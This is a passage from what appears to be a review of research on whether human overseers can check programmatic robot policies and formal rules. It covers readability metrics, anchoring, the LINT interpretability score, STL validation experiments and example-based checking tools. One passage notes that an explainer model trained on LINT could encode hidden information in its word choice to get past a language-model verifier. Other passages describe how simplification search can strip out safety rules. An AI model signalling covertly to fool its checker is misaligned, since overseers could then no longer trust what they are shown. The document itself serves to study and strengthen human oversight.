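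Rong and colleagues offer several explanations. A few extreme values dominate a method's total, and many of these come from numbers, type names or punctuation that would not confuse a person. Readers also often disagree about whether a method is hard, and the results depend on which language model is used. Perplexity may therefore be more useful for pointing an overseer to a particular line than for scoring a whole policy. But a natural-looking fault, such as the robot's exception for late deliveries, could still have low perplexity.

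### How a displayed score changes opinions

Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* that a metric can influence people even if it measures nothing. They recruited 45 software engineering students and analysed results from 43. Each student worked on the same three Java methods from well-known open-source projects. Next to the code, the screen showed a made-up score for how hard it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). About half the students saw a score of 4 for every method, and the others saw 8.

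The researchers warned the students that there might be bugs. For five inputs to each method, students had to work out what the method would return and what it should return according to its documentation. They then rated how hard the method was to understand on the same scale from 0 to 10.

| Displayed score | Average total rating for three methods (out of 30) | Average performance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
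| 4 | 15.40 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 20.83 | 0.37 |

The difference in ratings was large (Cohen's d = 1.29), almost half of the difference between the displayed scores. This is an example of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. The displayed score had no detectable effect on performance, measured as speed and correctness combined, but the experiment had too few students to rule out a medium-sized effect in either direction.

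The result weakens SonarSource's evidence that developers accept its metric. A team that sees a bad score next to a piece of code may decide the code is bad and rewrite it, whether or not the metric is valid. Researchers comparing a metric with people's opinions therefore have to hide the scores from participants, as Esposito and colleagues did.

Anchoring could harm an overseer's work more than it harmed the students'. The students had to work through five inputs for every method, however easy they thought it was. An overseer usually decides how many states to check, and may check fewer after seeing a reassuring score next to the robot's policy. The experiment was not designed to detect that effect. It would be safer to show the score to whoever assigns the work and keep it from the overseer until after the verdict.

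### Ranking, screening and finding faults

Metrics are most useful when their errors do little harm. The search by Siboni and colleagues for a rolling-mill controller produced dozens of candidates, more than an expert could inspect. If several candidates perform equally well, an engineer could use a metric to decide which to inspect first. If the metric ranked them wrongly, the overseer would at worst get a program somewhat harder to read than another. A metric can also help with planning, because the pooled correlation with time suggests that policies with high Cognitive Complexity will usually take longer to check.

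Readability metrics predict understanding best when the code wasn't written to score well on them. A search program rewarded for low Cognitive Complexity might learn to write "elif" instead of "else" and "if", which would help an overseer very little. It might also replace several conditions with one long weighted sum, which would lower the policy's complexity scores but make the policy harder to check.

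Even a metric that perfectly predicted how well people understand code would not show whether a policy contains a fault. Once an engineer has deleted the robot's exception for late deliveries, the policy becomes sound only when the rule about people also moves above the battery rule. The programs before and after that move contain exactly the same lines in a different order:

| Order of the rules | States that break the intent | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive Complexity |
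|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, person, parcel | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Person, battery, parcel | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Any metric that only counts lines, names, symbols or conditions will give both programs the same score.

An overseer's chance of noticing a fault depends on the intent behind the policy as well as the code, as the flat and nested versions of the robot's policy showed. A metric calculated from the code alone ignores the intent, so it can't reliably predict even that chance.

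Simple-looking code may even make people less likely to look for problems. Ten of the 12 classes that Esposito and colleagues used had known problems, such as duplicated code or unfinished functions. An average of 70% of developers reported a problem in the four with the highest Cognitive Complexity (36 or more), compared with 49% in the other six (6 or less). This may be because several of the simpler classes had only minor problems, or because people assume complicated code must have something wrong with it. Most of the problems also concerned style or maintenance rather than logic. But if low scores made problems easier to notice, we would expect the opposite pattern.

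## Interpretability scores for policy programs

A readability metric scores a policy like any other code. But a policy acts repeatedly in an environment that its actions change, and it often comes from a search for high reward. Researchers have therefore designed scores specifically for policies. Most are meant to measure simulatability, a reader's ability to predict a policy's actions.

### Predicting one action and predicting behaviour

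The direct way to measure simulatability is to ask people to predict an agent's actions from its policy. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) showed people a policy and some states from Atari games, and asked them to work out the agent's action by hand. *ReShap* used the same task a year later. Both studies also asked people to watch clips of agents and rate how much they trusted the agents, which people can do without reading the policy.

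People can predict a single action without knowing where a series of actions will lead. Bashir (2024), in *LINT*, set a higher standard, under which readers of an interpretable program can anticipate both its behaviour and the outcome. Karel the Robot shows the difference. Karel is a simulated robot, originally designed for teaching programming, that moves around a grid and puts down or picks up markers. A search program found this policy for reaching a marker in a maze:

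```
while there is no marker here:
    if the right is clear:
        turn right
    else:
        while the front is not clear:
            turn left
    move
```

Anyone who knows which squares around Karel are free can predict its next move. It takes more thought to realise that Karel is following the wall on its right. Whether this leads Karel to the marker depends on the maze.

Policies found by search can also contain steps that no programmer would write, because a search program keeps whatever earns the most reward, while people usually write code for other people to understand. Another Karel policy includes the sequence "turn left, move, turn left, turn left, move". If nothing is in the way, Karel ends up where it started but turned to the right, so a programmer would have written "turn right".

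### Rebuilding a policy from a description

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a score that needs no human readers. They called it LINT, short for "LLM-based interpretability". It assumes that a policy is interpretable if a description of its behaviour in ordinary language is enough to rebuild it. They used GPT-4 for the first three steps:

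1. An "explainer" reads the policy and describes what the agent does, without programming jargon or line-by-line instructions.
2. A "verifier" checks that the description follows those rules. If it doesn't, the explainer writes another.
3. A "reconstructor" reads the description, but not the original policy, and writes a new policy from it.
4. Ordinary software compares the behaviour of the two policies.

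Without the rules in the first step, the explainer could dictate the code. Even a neural network would then get a high score, because the explainer could list all the network's weights.

The researchers later settled on two ways of comparing behaviour. In these formulas, π is the original policy and π′ is the rebuilt one:

```
action agreement  = (1/|S|) × Σ [π(s) = π′(s)]           for all states s in S

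return difference = (1/|I|) × Σ |R(π, s) − R(π′, s)|     for all starting states s in I
```

The square bracket is 1 if both policies choose the same action and 0 otherwise, so the first formula gives the share of states in S in which they agree. S contains the states that the original policy visits when it runs. R is a policy's total reward from a given start. A perfect reconstruction has an action agreement of 1 and a return difference of 0.

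For the maze policy, GPT-4 wrote that Karel turns right whenever it can, otherwise turns left until the way ahead is clear, and then moves forward. From this description, it wrote a new policy:

```
while there is no marker here:
    if the right is clear:
        turn right
        move
    else if the front is clear:
        move
    else:
        turn left
```

Unlike the original, this version checks the right again after every left turn. The extra check makes no difference in a maze, because after the turn the wall that was in front of Karel is on its right. The two policies behaved identically, but a reader has to picture Karel turning to see why.

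In *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis later tested LINT on policies for Karel and for MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. They made some policies harder to read by adding code that never changed the agent's actions. For 20 MicroRTS policies, average action agreement fell from 0.72 to 0.65 with a little of this code and 0.58 with more. For five Karel policies, it fell from 0.33 to 0.18 and then 0.09.

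The MicroRTS action agreement of 0.72 may be little better than what two unrelated policies would achieve. In 2023, Bashir and colleagues found that a policy picked at random from the same pool agreed with the original in 73% of states, partly because so many actions in the game consist of workers gathering resources. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different samples of policies. The 2023 reconstructions reached about 0.94, but the researchers kept the best of five attempts for each policy, whereas they later averaged all five.

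### Asking people about the same policies

Bashir and colleagues also had people judge some of these policies. They recruited 60 people for MicroRTS and 33 for Karel through the mailing lists of two computer science departments in different countries. The MicroRTS group rated their programming experience at 1.8 on average and the Karel group at 2.7, on a scale from 1 (beginner) to 4 (expert).

Participants first read a tutorial on the game and its programming language and answered some practice questions. For each policy, they then rated how interpretable it was from 1 to 5, and chose which of several videos best matched its behaviour. These are the results for Karel, where LINT is the action agreement:

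| Karel's task | LINT | Average rating | Correct video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a marker on a staircase | 0.93 | 4.25 | 75% |
| Find a marker in a maze | 0.63 | 4.03 | 69% |
| Put a marker in each corner | 0.01 | 2.94 | 56% |
| Put a marker in every square | 0.02 | 2.53 | 66% |
| Put a second marker on each existing one | 0.05 | 3.09 | 31% |

Bashir and colleagues do not say how many videos people chose from, so the chance level is unknown. People who guessed would be right 33% of the time with three videos and 25% with four. The 31% for the last policy therefore does not clearly show that anyone understood it. The 66% for the policy with the lowest rating may overstate how well people understood it, since some participants said they could easily rule out some of the videos.

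LINT also depends on the language model's ability. GPT-4 almost completely failed to rebuild the policy for the four corners, although more than half of the participants picked the right video. A current model would probably do much better, which would raise the score without making the policy easier for people to read.

For MicroRTS, participants saw two policies, each in its original form and with useless code added:

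| Policy | LINT | Average rating | Correct video |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 0.75 | 3.90 | 56% |
| A, with useless code | 0.71 | 3.40 | 49% |
| B, original | 0.84 | 3.90 | 59% |
| B, with useless code | 0.70 | 3.19 | 40% |

The useless code significantly lowered people's ratings but did not significantly reduce correct choices. Lubo Argumedo's experiment on nesting had a similar result. However, correct choices fell by 19 percentage points for policy B, so a larger experiment might well find an effect.

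LINT's correlation with individual ratings was 0.45 for Karel and 0.28 for MicroRTS. Its correlation with correct choices was only 0.20 and 0.13. All four correlations were statistically significant.

The correlations with correct choices make LINT look worse than it is. Each policy has a single LINT score but yes/no answers from dozens of people, who gave different answers about the same policy. Even a score that exactly matched each policy's share of correct answers would have had a correlation of only about 0.31 for Karel and 0.15 for MicroRTS. LINT's correlations with those shares are higher, at 0.66 for Karel and 0.87 for MicroRTS.

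But that leaves five Karel policies and four MicroRTS policies, too few to rule out chance (p-values of about 0.23 and 0.13). Counting lines works about as well, with correlations of −0.82 and −0.87. Bashir and colleagues reject line counts because some deliberately unreadable programs are very short. LINT scored such programs correctly, giving 0 to ten C programs that had won a contest for unreadable code and 1 to plain programs for the same tasks. But the studies with people do not show that LINT beats a line count on policies like these.

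It did work better than asking GPT-4 directly how interpretable each policy was. GPT-4's direct ratings had almost no correlation with people's ratings for Karel (0.02) and a slightly negative one for MicroRTS (−0.16). GPT-4 also gave both MicroRTS policies higher scores after the researchers added useless code to them.

Neither study asked people whether a policy did what it was supposed to do. A video shows only one run, so a policy that fails only in a rare state could look the same as a correct one. Choosing the right video therefore shows a rough grasp of the policy's usual behaviour, and people may do it by eliminating the others.

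### Whether the model needs the description

A language model might rebuild or predict a policy from what it already knows about the task. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) suspected that a language model used in earlier work to explain policies written as equations had drawn its explanations from its knowledge of the task rather than from the equations.

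*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of a similar problem in tests where language models replace human readers. The models had to predict how a classifier would label pieces of text. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a model that always gave the true label would match it only 50% of the time. Yet on several datasets, models matched more than 70% of the classifier's answers after seeing only the task and the names of the labels. Explanations of the classifier usually raised the match rate only slightly.

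Researchers still use such tests in place of people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a model's success at prediction to estimate how useful explanations are to humans, citing earlier evidence that the two are correlated. This may be reasonable for some tasks, but the estimate could be too high when the model can guess the answer.

In 2023, Bashir and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could reproduce a MicroRTS policy by guessing. They had it write policies from a description of the map alone and kept the best of five. These policies had the same result as the original (a win, draw or loss) in 42% of matches, compared with 84% for policies rebuilt from a description of the original, so the policy descriptions did convey some information. Policies for Karel's tasks may be easier to guess, since following a wall is a well-known way through a maze,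 but the researchers don't report this test for Karel.

Poché and colleagues recommend testing more of the cases the classifier gets wrong, because general knowledge helps less there. For a policy, the equivalent is to test states in which it acts against the intent. A reader or model that assumes the warehouse robot behaves sensibly will predict that it stops for a person, which is right in many states but wrong when the battery is low.

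### Running time and size

In their 2025 distillation study, Kohler and colleagues measured how long a computer takes to calculate one action and how many bytes the policy occupies, without using human subjects or language models as judges. Running time stands in for the effort of working out a single action, and size for the effort of reading the whole policy. The effort of working out an action can matter more for policies than for other models, because someone following an agent may have to consult its policy at every step.

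A policy's running time also depends on the software that runs it. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues timed decision trees at 236 microseconds per action in a standard library and 79 microseconds after conversion to Python if-statements. The conversion made the trees three times as fast without simplifying their logic. The 2025 study used plain Python translations of every policy, including the neural networks, so none could gain an advantage from a faster library.

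By these measures, more interpretable policies did not necessarily earn less reward, and sometimes earned more. No single type of policy offered the best balance of reward and interpretability on every task. Designers therefore can't assume that a small program must perform worse or that decision trees are always the best choice.

Calling these scores "interpretability" is justified only if policies that take a computer more time or space also take a person more effort. Kohler and colleagues argue that their proxies lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, but they did not run a user study on their own policies. The assumption is plausible for large differences, such as between a tree with four conditions and a network with thousands of weights, but weaker for small ones. For example, a computer can negate a condition almost instantly, but the programmers in the experiment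 by Ajami and colleagues often misread long negated conditions.

Researchers also disagree about whether people can understand oblique decision trees, which can test combinations of inputs, such as the player's position minus the ball's. Running time cannot settle this, because a computer subtracts almost instantly whether or not a person can see what the result means. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues argued that people can easily understand such differences because they often represent distances. Bashir and colleagues expect most programmers to find oblique trees uninterpretable, because readers have to follow a chain of these calculations, although experts might manage small trees.

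### How the warehouse robot would score

The warehouse robot's policy is easy to describe: "If the battery is low, the robot goes to the charger. Otherwise, it stops for anyone within two metres unless the delivery is late. If it doesn't stop, it takes its parcel to the dock, or goes to the shelf if it has none." A good language model could rebuild the policy exactly from this description, which would give the policy a perfect LINT score of 1. The sound version is equally easy to describe and would also score 1. LINT compares a policy with its own reconstruction, so the score doesn't depend on what the policy was intended to do.

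A description that leaves out the danger might still get a high LINT score. Suppose the explainer omits the words "unless the delivery is late". The rebuilt policy then differs from the original in 2 of the 16 states, so action agreement is 14/16, or 0.875, if every state counts equally. But LINT measures agreement on the states that come up when a policy runs. If those two make up only one in 200 of the states that the robot encounters, the score is 0.995. An overseer who read the description would believe that late deliveries were no exception, even though its score was almost perfect.

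The two states in which the policies differ would be more useful to the overseer than the score. They show exactly where the description misrepresents the code, and in both states the robot endangers people. A tool could list such states next to the description. But the list would not help with the battery rule, because the description of that rule is correct.

Kohler and colleagues' proxies have a different problem. The next table gives the size of several versions of the robot's policy, written the same way as in the section on program size. Instead of running time, it gives the average number of conditions a computer has to check per action across all 16 states.

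| Version of the policy | States that break the intent | Conditions checked | Size in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nested | 6 | 2.63 | 380 |
| Original, flat | 6 | 2.13 | 129 |
| Flat, without the exception for late deliveries | 4 | 1.75 | 116 |
| The same, with the rule about people first | 0 | 1.75 | 116 |
| Flat, without the rule about people | 8 | 1.50 | 82 |

The policy that never stops for anyone gets the best scores. As with the general code metrics, the sound version scores the same as a version that is unsafe in four states, and the flat form of the original scores better than the nested form.

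### Choosing policies by their scores

An automatic search could easily produce the last row of the table. Ringer and Tokic simplify a decision tree by making an edit, rerunning the policy to measure its reward and interpretability proxies, and keeping the edit only if a test shows that the results are not meaningfully worse. This protects the reward, but if the warehouse robot's reward counts only parcels delivered, deleting the rule about people would pass the test, because a robot that never stops delivers at least as many parcels. The policy would become shorter, faster to run and easier to describe, while the number of states that break the intent would rise from six to eight.

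A designer could prevent this with a reward that penalizes moving near people, but only if somebody has already thought of the danger. Otherwise, pressure to simplify will tend to remove whatever doesn't earn reward, including precautions.

Bashir and colleagues warn against using LINT as a training target. An explainer trained to raise the score might ignore the rules about plain language and produce descriptions that people can't interpret but that still let the reconstructor rebuild the policy exactly. It could, for example, signal the order of the rules through its choice of words. The verifier is meant to prevent this, but it is also a language model, and training could produce descriptions that get past it. Bashir and colleagues suggest that future work might find a way to keep the descriptions readable during training.

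They also suggest that interpretability metrics could help select which of several programs to show a user. Choosing by score carries little risk when there are three or four candidates that people have already tested for safety. With thousands of candidates, it starts to resemble training on the score, because the winner is likely to be a policy whose score is too high for reasons unrelated to how well people understand it. LINT is especially vulnerable to this problem because its scores vary between runs. The maze policy averaged only 0.63 but got a perfect score in one run.

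## Experiments in which people checked a robot's formal rules

Bashir and colleagues asked people to match a policy with a video, which did not require judging whether the policy did its job. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested something closer to an overseer's task. In two experiments, they showed people a robot's rules, written as formulas in signal temporal logic rather than as programs, and asked whether a robot that followed the rules would always win a game.

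### Rules that limit behaviour

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes how measured quantities, such as a robot's position, may change over time. Here is a simple rule for a robot on a grid:

```
always, from step 0 to step 30:  row >= 3
```

"Always" in this rule means that the robot must be in row 3 or higher at every step from 0 to 30. If the rule used "eventually" instead, the robot would have to be there at only one or more of those steps. Logicians write "always" as G (for "globally") and "eventually" as F (for "finally"). They can join rules with "and", "or" and "not", or put one rule inside another.

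A policy program gives the robot's action in each state. An STL rule only limits what the robot may do, and planning software then chooses a path that obeys it. An overseer therefore has to consider every path the rules allow. If a robot can stay put or move in four directions, it has 5³⁰ (nearly 10²¹) possible sequences of moves in 30 steps, too many to check one by one. STL is easier to check in another respect, because a rule can state an outcome directly, while someone reading a program has to work out where its actions lead.

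Suppose the robot starts in column 1, row 4. It wins if it reaches column 8, row 4 within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent, who stands still in column 5, row 1. These rules look sufficient:

```
always,     from step 0 to step 30:  row >= 3
eventually, from step 0 to step 30:  column = 8
eventually, from step 0 to step 30:  row = 4
```

The first rule keeps the robot away from the opponent. The robot satisfies the third rule before it moves, because it starts in row 4. It can then drive to column 8, row 6 and stay there, which obeys all three rules but loses the game. Preventing this requires combining the last two rules into one, "eventually, column = 8 and row = 4". An overseer who pictures the obvious path, straight along row 4, will see a win and may not check other paths.

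### A survey of untested claims

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) first reviewed research that calls such rules interpretable, searching a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with interpretability, explainability or transparency. Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal rules. Three of the 25 cited social science to support their method, but none built those findings into it. None had anyone except the authors try to interpret the rules.

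This was a small keyword search, but the result fits the much larger survey of explainable AI by Suh and colleagues. Siu and colleagues also quote some of the rules from this literature. One that they call a simple case is equivalent to this:

```
if always, from time 470 to 491:         z < 1.69
then always, from time 473 to 490:       v_y >= 3.31
otherwise eventually, from 473 to 491:   y < 10.54
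```

Every part of this rule has an exact meaning, yet it is hard to predict what a system that follows it will do. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse having a precise meaning with being interpretable to people.

### Judging rules for capture the flag

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults from a pool of volunteers and from research groups in formal methods (the use of mathematical logic to specify and verify systems). Participants first learned the game and the notation, and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases chosen at random from a set of 60.

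A case consisted of a map and a set of rules for the blue team, which had to reach a flag and bring it home. On some maps there were red players to avoid, but they never moved. MIT News sums up the question as "If the robot follows these rules exactly, does it always win?" Participants could give three answers:

- The rules are valid, because every path they allow wins.
- The rules are invalid, because no path can satisfy them.
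- The rules are invalid, because they allow a path that loses.

Participants earned money for each correct answer, and the top scorers earned a bonus. On average, they got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 cases were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%, higher than the average participant.

That comparison is slightly unfair, because participants had to give the right reason for rejecting rules. If they rejected a losing set of rules as impossible to satisfy, their answer counted as wrong, even though an overseer who did the same would have kept the robot from using those rules. The 45% therefore understates how often participants would have made the right decision.

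Siu and colleagues presented the rules in three formats: a formula, indented English text and a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. Neither did the number of symbols (17 to 49) or the depth of the syntax tree (2 to 4). Participants tended to make slightly more mistakes on more complex rules, and the researchers suspect that stronger influences hid a real effect of complexity.

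### A tendency to approve

Whether the rules were valid mattered much more. Participants were right more often than wrong when the rules were valid (Cohen's d = 0.82), but wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss (d = −1.12).

Someone who guessed at random among the three answers would be wrong two thirds of the time on both kinds of rule. Guessing could explain the poor result on losing rules but not the good result on valid ones. A tendency to answer "valid" would explain both, since someone with that tendency would be right about valid rules whether or not they understood them. An analysis has to use both kinds of rule to separate this tendency from skill.

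Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning path and stopped when they found it. Finding one such path would be enough for them to approve the three faulty rules for the robot that starts in row 4. Siu and colleagues also mention earlier psychological evidence that people take longer to process negative information and tend to avoid the effort of doing so.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right. They were only very slightly less confident when they were wrong (d = 0.09). The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were very confident both when they were right and when they were wrong. Across all participants, familiarity with formal methods correlated modestly with higher scores (0.28).

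### Making people draw example paths

If people approve rules after imagining one winning path, making them explore more paths might help. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a follow-up experiment in which 55 people each judged ten cases. The robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps while keeping away from opponents who did not move. The rules used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols, and participants answered only "valid" or "invalid".

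A control group only gave verdicts. Two other groups had to draw three paths on the map that obeyed the rules and won before calling the rules valid, or one path that obeyed the rules and lost before calling them invalid. In one of these two groups, software rejected any path that broke the rules.

| Group | Correct verdicts | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
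| Drew paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time but did not significantly improve accuracy. However, the groups were small, and the exercise could still have a useful effect. The reported averages and spreads give a rough 95% confidence interval of −6 to 16 percentage points for the difference in accuracy between the feedback and control groups.

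The gain may have been small partly because rules that allow a loss usually allow many wins too, so a participant can draw three winning paths without finding the fault. A single losing path that obeys the rules proves that they are faulty, just as a witness state does for a policy program.

The paths also showed that some participants who correctly rejected faulty rules had not found a real fault. They had drawn a losing path that the rules ruled out. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rules they were supposed to obey. When the rules did allow a loss, people who wrongly approved them were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules than people who rightly rejected them.

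Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rules, so the tendency to approve did not clearly reappear. Some participants looked for ways the rules could fail. One described imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, then checking whether the rules would let it. The researchers suggest training people to look for such cases or having software generate them.

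### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

The second experiment's higher score does not mean that people had become better at checking rules, because guessing gives 50% with two possible answers but only 33% with the first experiment's three. On a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100, the first experiment scores about 18 and the second 30.

Even that adjustment assumes that people who don't know the answer are equally likely to pick each option. In the first experiment, someone who always approved would have scored about 50%, well above the score expected from guessing that way. In the second, their score would have equaled the share of the ten cases that were valid.

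The experiments also used different games and rules. The second experiment's rules had 43 to 97 symbols, so most were longer than any in the first, but participants did not have to work out whether the robot could bring a flag home. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who gave up, for example by spending less than a minute per question in the control group. Their 65% is therefore for people who kept trying, which is reasonable for testing a teaching method but may be too high for a group of real overseers.

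### What people misread in temporal logic

Some participants may have misunderstood the rules themselves, rather than failing to work out what they implied. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied such misunderstandings in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022). They examined linear temporal logic (LTL), which is related to STL but uses yes/no statements and a sequence of states instead of measured quantities and time intervals.

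The researchers first had 90 students write questions for one another, then used the most revealing questions in three more rounds. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a particular sequence of states satisfied a formula.

| Participants | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
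| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Reading was easier than writing, which is somewhat encouraging for overseers, who mainly read. But some of the reading errors would matter a great deal in a safety rule. One was to assume that a formula applied at all times when it applied only at the start. These two formulas for the warehouse robot look almost the same:

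```
if person_near then stop
always (if person_near then stop)
```

In LTL, the first formula applies only to the initial state, so it allows the robot to drive straight at anyone who arrives later. A reader who takes the formula as an English sentence will assume it means "always" and approve it.

Another common error concerned "until". In LTL, "wait until the path is clear" also requires the path to become clear eventually. Many participants thought that waiting forever would satisfy such a formula. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud made this mistake when they translated formulas into English.

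Experts make these errors too. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed 24 people, reached through a research symposium, about a version of LTL for sequences that end. Their answers were wrong 8% of the time when they matched sequences with formulas, 20% when they described formulas and 34% when they wrote them.

These studies explain some of the difficulty with STL, but probably not most of it. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data on matching sequences with formulas and found that people had done much better than the participants in Siu and colleagues' own experiment. Judging one given sequence is easier than judging all the sequences that a rule allows. People in the 2022 data also seemed to find it harder to recognise a sequence that broke the formula than one that satisfied it.

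### Which objections apply to code

Defenders of policy programs could reasonably object that most participants were novices. Of the 62 people in the first experiment, 49 had little or no familiarity with formal methods, and experts were also rare in the second. The few experts in the first did only somewhat better, but they may not have had the most relevant expertise. Siu and colleagues point out that people who work on formal methods seldom check rules by hand, and that experience in auditing or quality assurance may be more useful.

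Participants also learned the game and the notation in only one session, while a programmer who checks a Python policy may have read Python for years. The 45% is therefore a poor estimate for programmers. It may be a better estimate for policies in a special-purpose language, which an overseer might also have to learn from a brief introduction.

Unfamiliar symbols seem to account for less of people's difficulty. Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve accuracy in the first experiment, and people still made many mistakes in the second, where the rules used words.

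*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the problem extends to ordinary code. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. The 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers, saw short Python functions with assertions that a language model had written. They had to assume each function was correct and decide whether the assertion described its behaviour correctly.

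Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases. Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy, and differences in complexity did not explain the gap. The researchers had set out to study explanations and did not expect this result, so it needs to be replicated. However, it closely resembles the pattern in the first STL experiment.

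In one case, a function returned the elements that two lists shared, each listed once. The incorrect assertion computed the expected result from the first list without removing repeats, so it would fail if a shared element appeared twice in that list. Only 10% of participants rejected this assertion, while 92% accepted the correct one for the same function. To see the problem, participants had to think of a list with a repeated element, much as the warehouse robot's overseer has to think of a low battery while a person is nearby.

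Participants did not always tend to approve. For a function about matching brackets, 82% rejected the incorrect assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one. Participants took an average of 123 seconds to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. When ten other programmers thought aloud, they mostly used counterexamples to confirm a suspicion they already had. An overseer may therefore never look for a counterexample if a policy looks sensible.

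Plain-English explanations did not improve accuracy overall. People were more confident when a comment left out part of an assertion's condition than when there was no comment. A description of the warehouse robot that leaves out "unless the delivery is late" could have the same effect.

The objection that the experiment used a game is harder to settle. The game gave participants a simple, exact goal, while the people who use a real robot may never have written down everything they want. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people struggle with such a simple goal, they will probably do worse with a complicated one. But a warehouse manager knows the building and has seen what goes wrong there, so they may think of dangerous cases that a volunteer would not. Participants also had less at stake, since they could lose only a small payment. These uncertainties apply equally to experiments with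 code.

MIT News reports that the rules in the first experiment were no longer than a paragraph, so the lack of a significant effect of complexity within that range provides little evidence about a program of several hundred lines. The experiments on nesting in code do not resolve this question either.

Programs are probably easier to check than rules in one respect. A policy program usually fixes a single action for each state, so its reader does not have to search through all the paths a planner might choose. But the reader of a large program still has to think of the right state to check.

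### Judging examples instead of formulas

If people have trouble thinking of the cases that matter, a tool could present those cases to them. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) describe a tool called PICK that does this. It works in four steps:

1. A user describes in English what a formula or policy should do.
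2. A language model writes several candidates.
3. The tool calculates specific cases that the candidates treat differently, and the user accepts or rejects each case.
4. The tool drops a candidate once it has disagreed with the user twice, and continues until one or none is left.

The researchers tested it on access-control policies, which permit or deny requests for access. One policy governed who could view and grade students' assignments. These policies are closer to the robot's policy program than STL rules are, because they give a definite decision for each request. Their rules can also interact in similar ways that are easy to miss, for example, when a teaching assistant is also a student.

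For each of three policies, participants received a description and four candidates, only one of which was correct. The control group read the candidates and chose one. The other groups judged example requests, with or without the candidates on the screen. Each group had 50 people, and the table shows the share who reached the correct policy.

| Policy | Read the candidates | Judged examples and saw the candidates | Judged examples only |
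|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading assignments | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Examples significantly improved accuracy on the accounting policy, both for people who could also see the candidates and for those who couldn't. On the grading policy, the improvement was significant only for people who could see the candidates (p = 0.043, against 0.070 for those who couldn't). On the third policy, it was not significant for either group. Still, accuracy was higher with examples in every case, rising from 44% to about 66% on average across the three policies. Seeing the candidates as well as the examples made no detectable difference.

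Mistakes with the tool may also have been safer. People who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the control group to eliminate every candidate, which left them with no policy instead of a wrong one. The researchers had not planned this comparison and did not test its statistical significance.

A test with regular expressions (patterns that describe which text to accept) is relevant to whether overseers would approve an incorrect policy. In one problem, about valid dates, none of the candidate expressions was correct. Only 26% of people who read the candidates said so. Among people who judged examples instead, 70% eliminated every candidate when they could see the candidates, and 66% did when they couldn't.

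The tool also helped novices with LTL. Over three problems, they reached the correct formula 56% of the time, while people with LTL training in two earlier studies wrote it correctly about 44% of the time. The novices judged examples while the trained participants had to write a formula, so these figures don't directly compare their skill.

*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to safety requirements. The software breaks a requirement into parts so that each example involves fewer variables. It then chooses examples that rule out about half of the remaining candidates whatever the user answers, so doubling the number of candidates adds only about one example.

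For the warehouse robot, such a tool could compare the original policy with a sound version that puts the rule about people first and makes no exception for late deliveries. The two differ in exactly the six states where the original breaks the intent. The tool might therefore prompt an overseer to decide whether the robot should drive to the charger when its battery is low and a person is standing beside it. An overseer who would never have thought of that state could easily answer no.

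But the tool can find such a state only if the candidates act differently in it. Suppose the alternative to the original policy removes the exception for late deliveries but keeps the battery rule first. The two candidates then differ in only two states, and the battery isn't low in either. Once the overseer has chosen between them, the tool may stop without showing a low-battery state, leaving the overseer with a policy that still violates the intent in four states.

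## What human code reviewers find and miss

A tool like PICK will miss some faults, so somebody still has to read the code. In code review, a developer reads a colleague's change and either approves it or asks for corrections. Researchers have studied reviewers by giving them code with faults in known places and recording which faults they report. Little of this code is a policy, but like an overseer, the reviewers often have to judge unfamiliar code without knowing whether anything is wrong with it.

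### Three causes of a miss

Suppose an overseer approves the warehouse robot's original policy, which sends the robot to the charger when its battery is low even if a person is nearby. There are three possible explanations:

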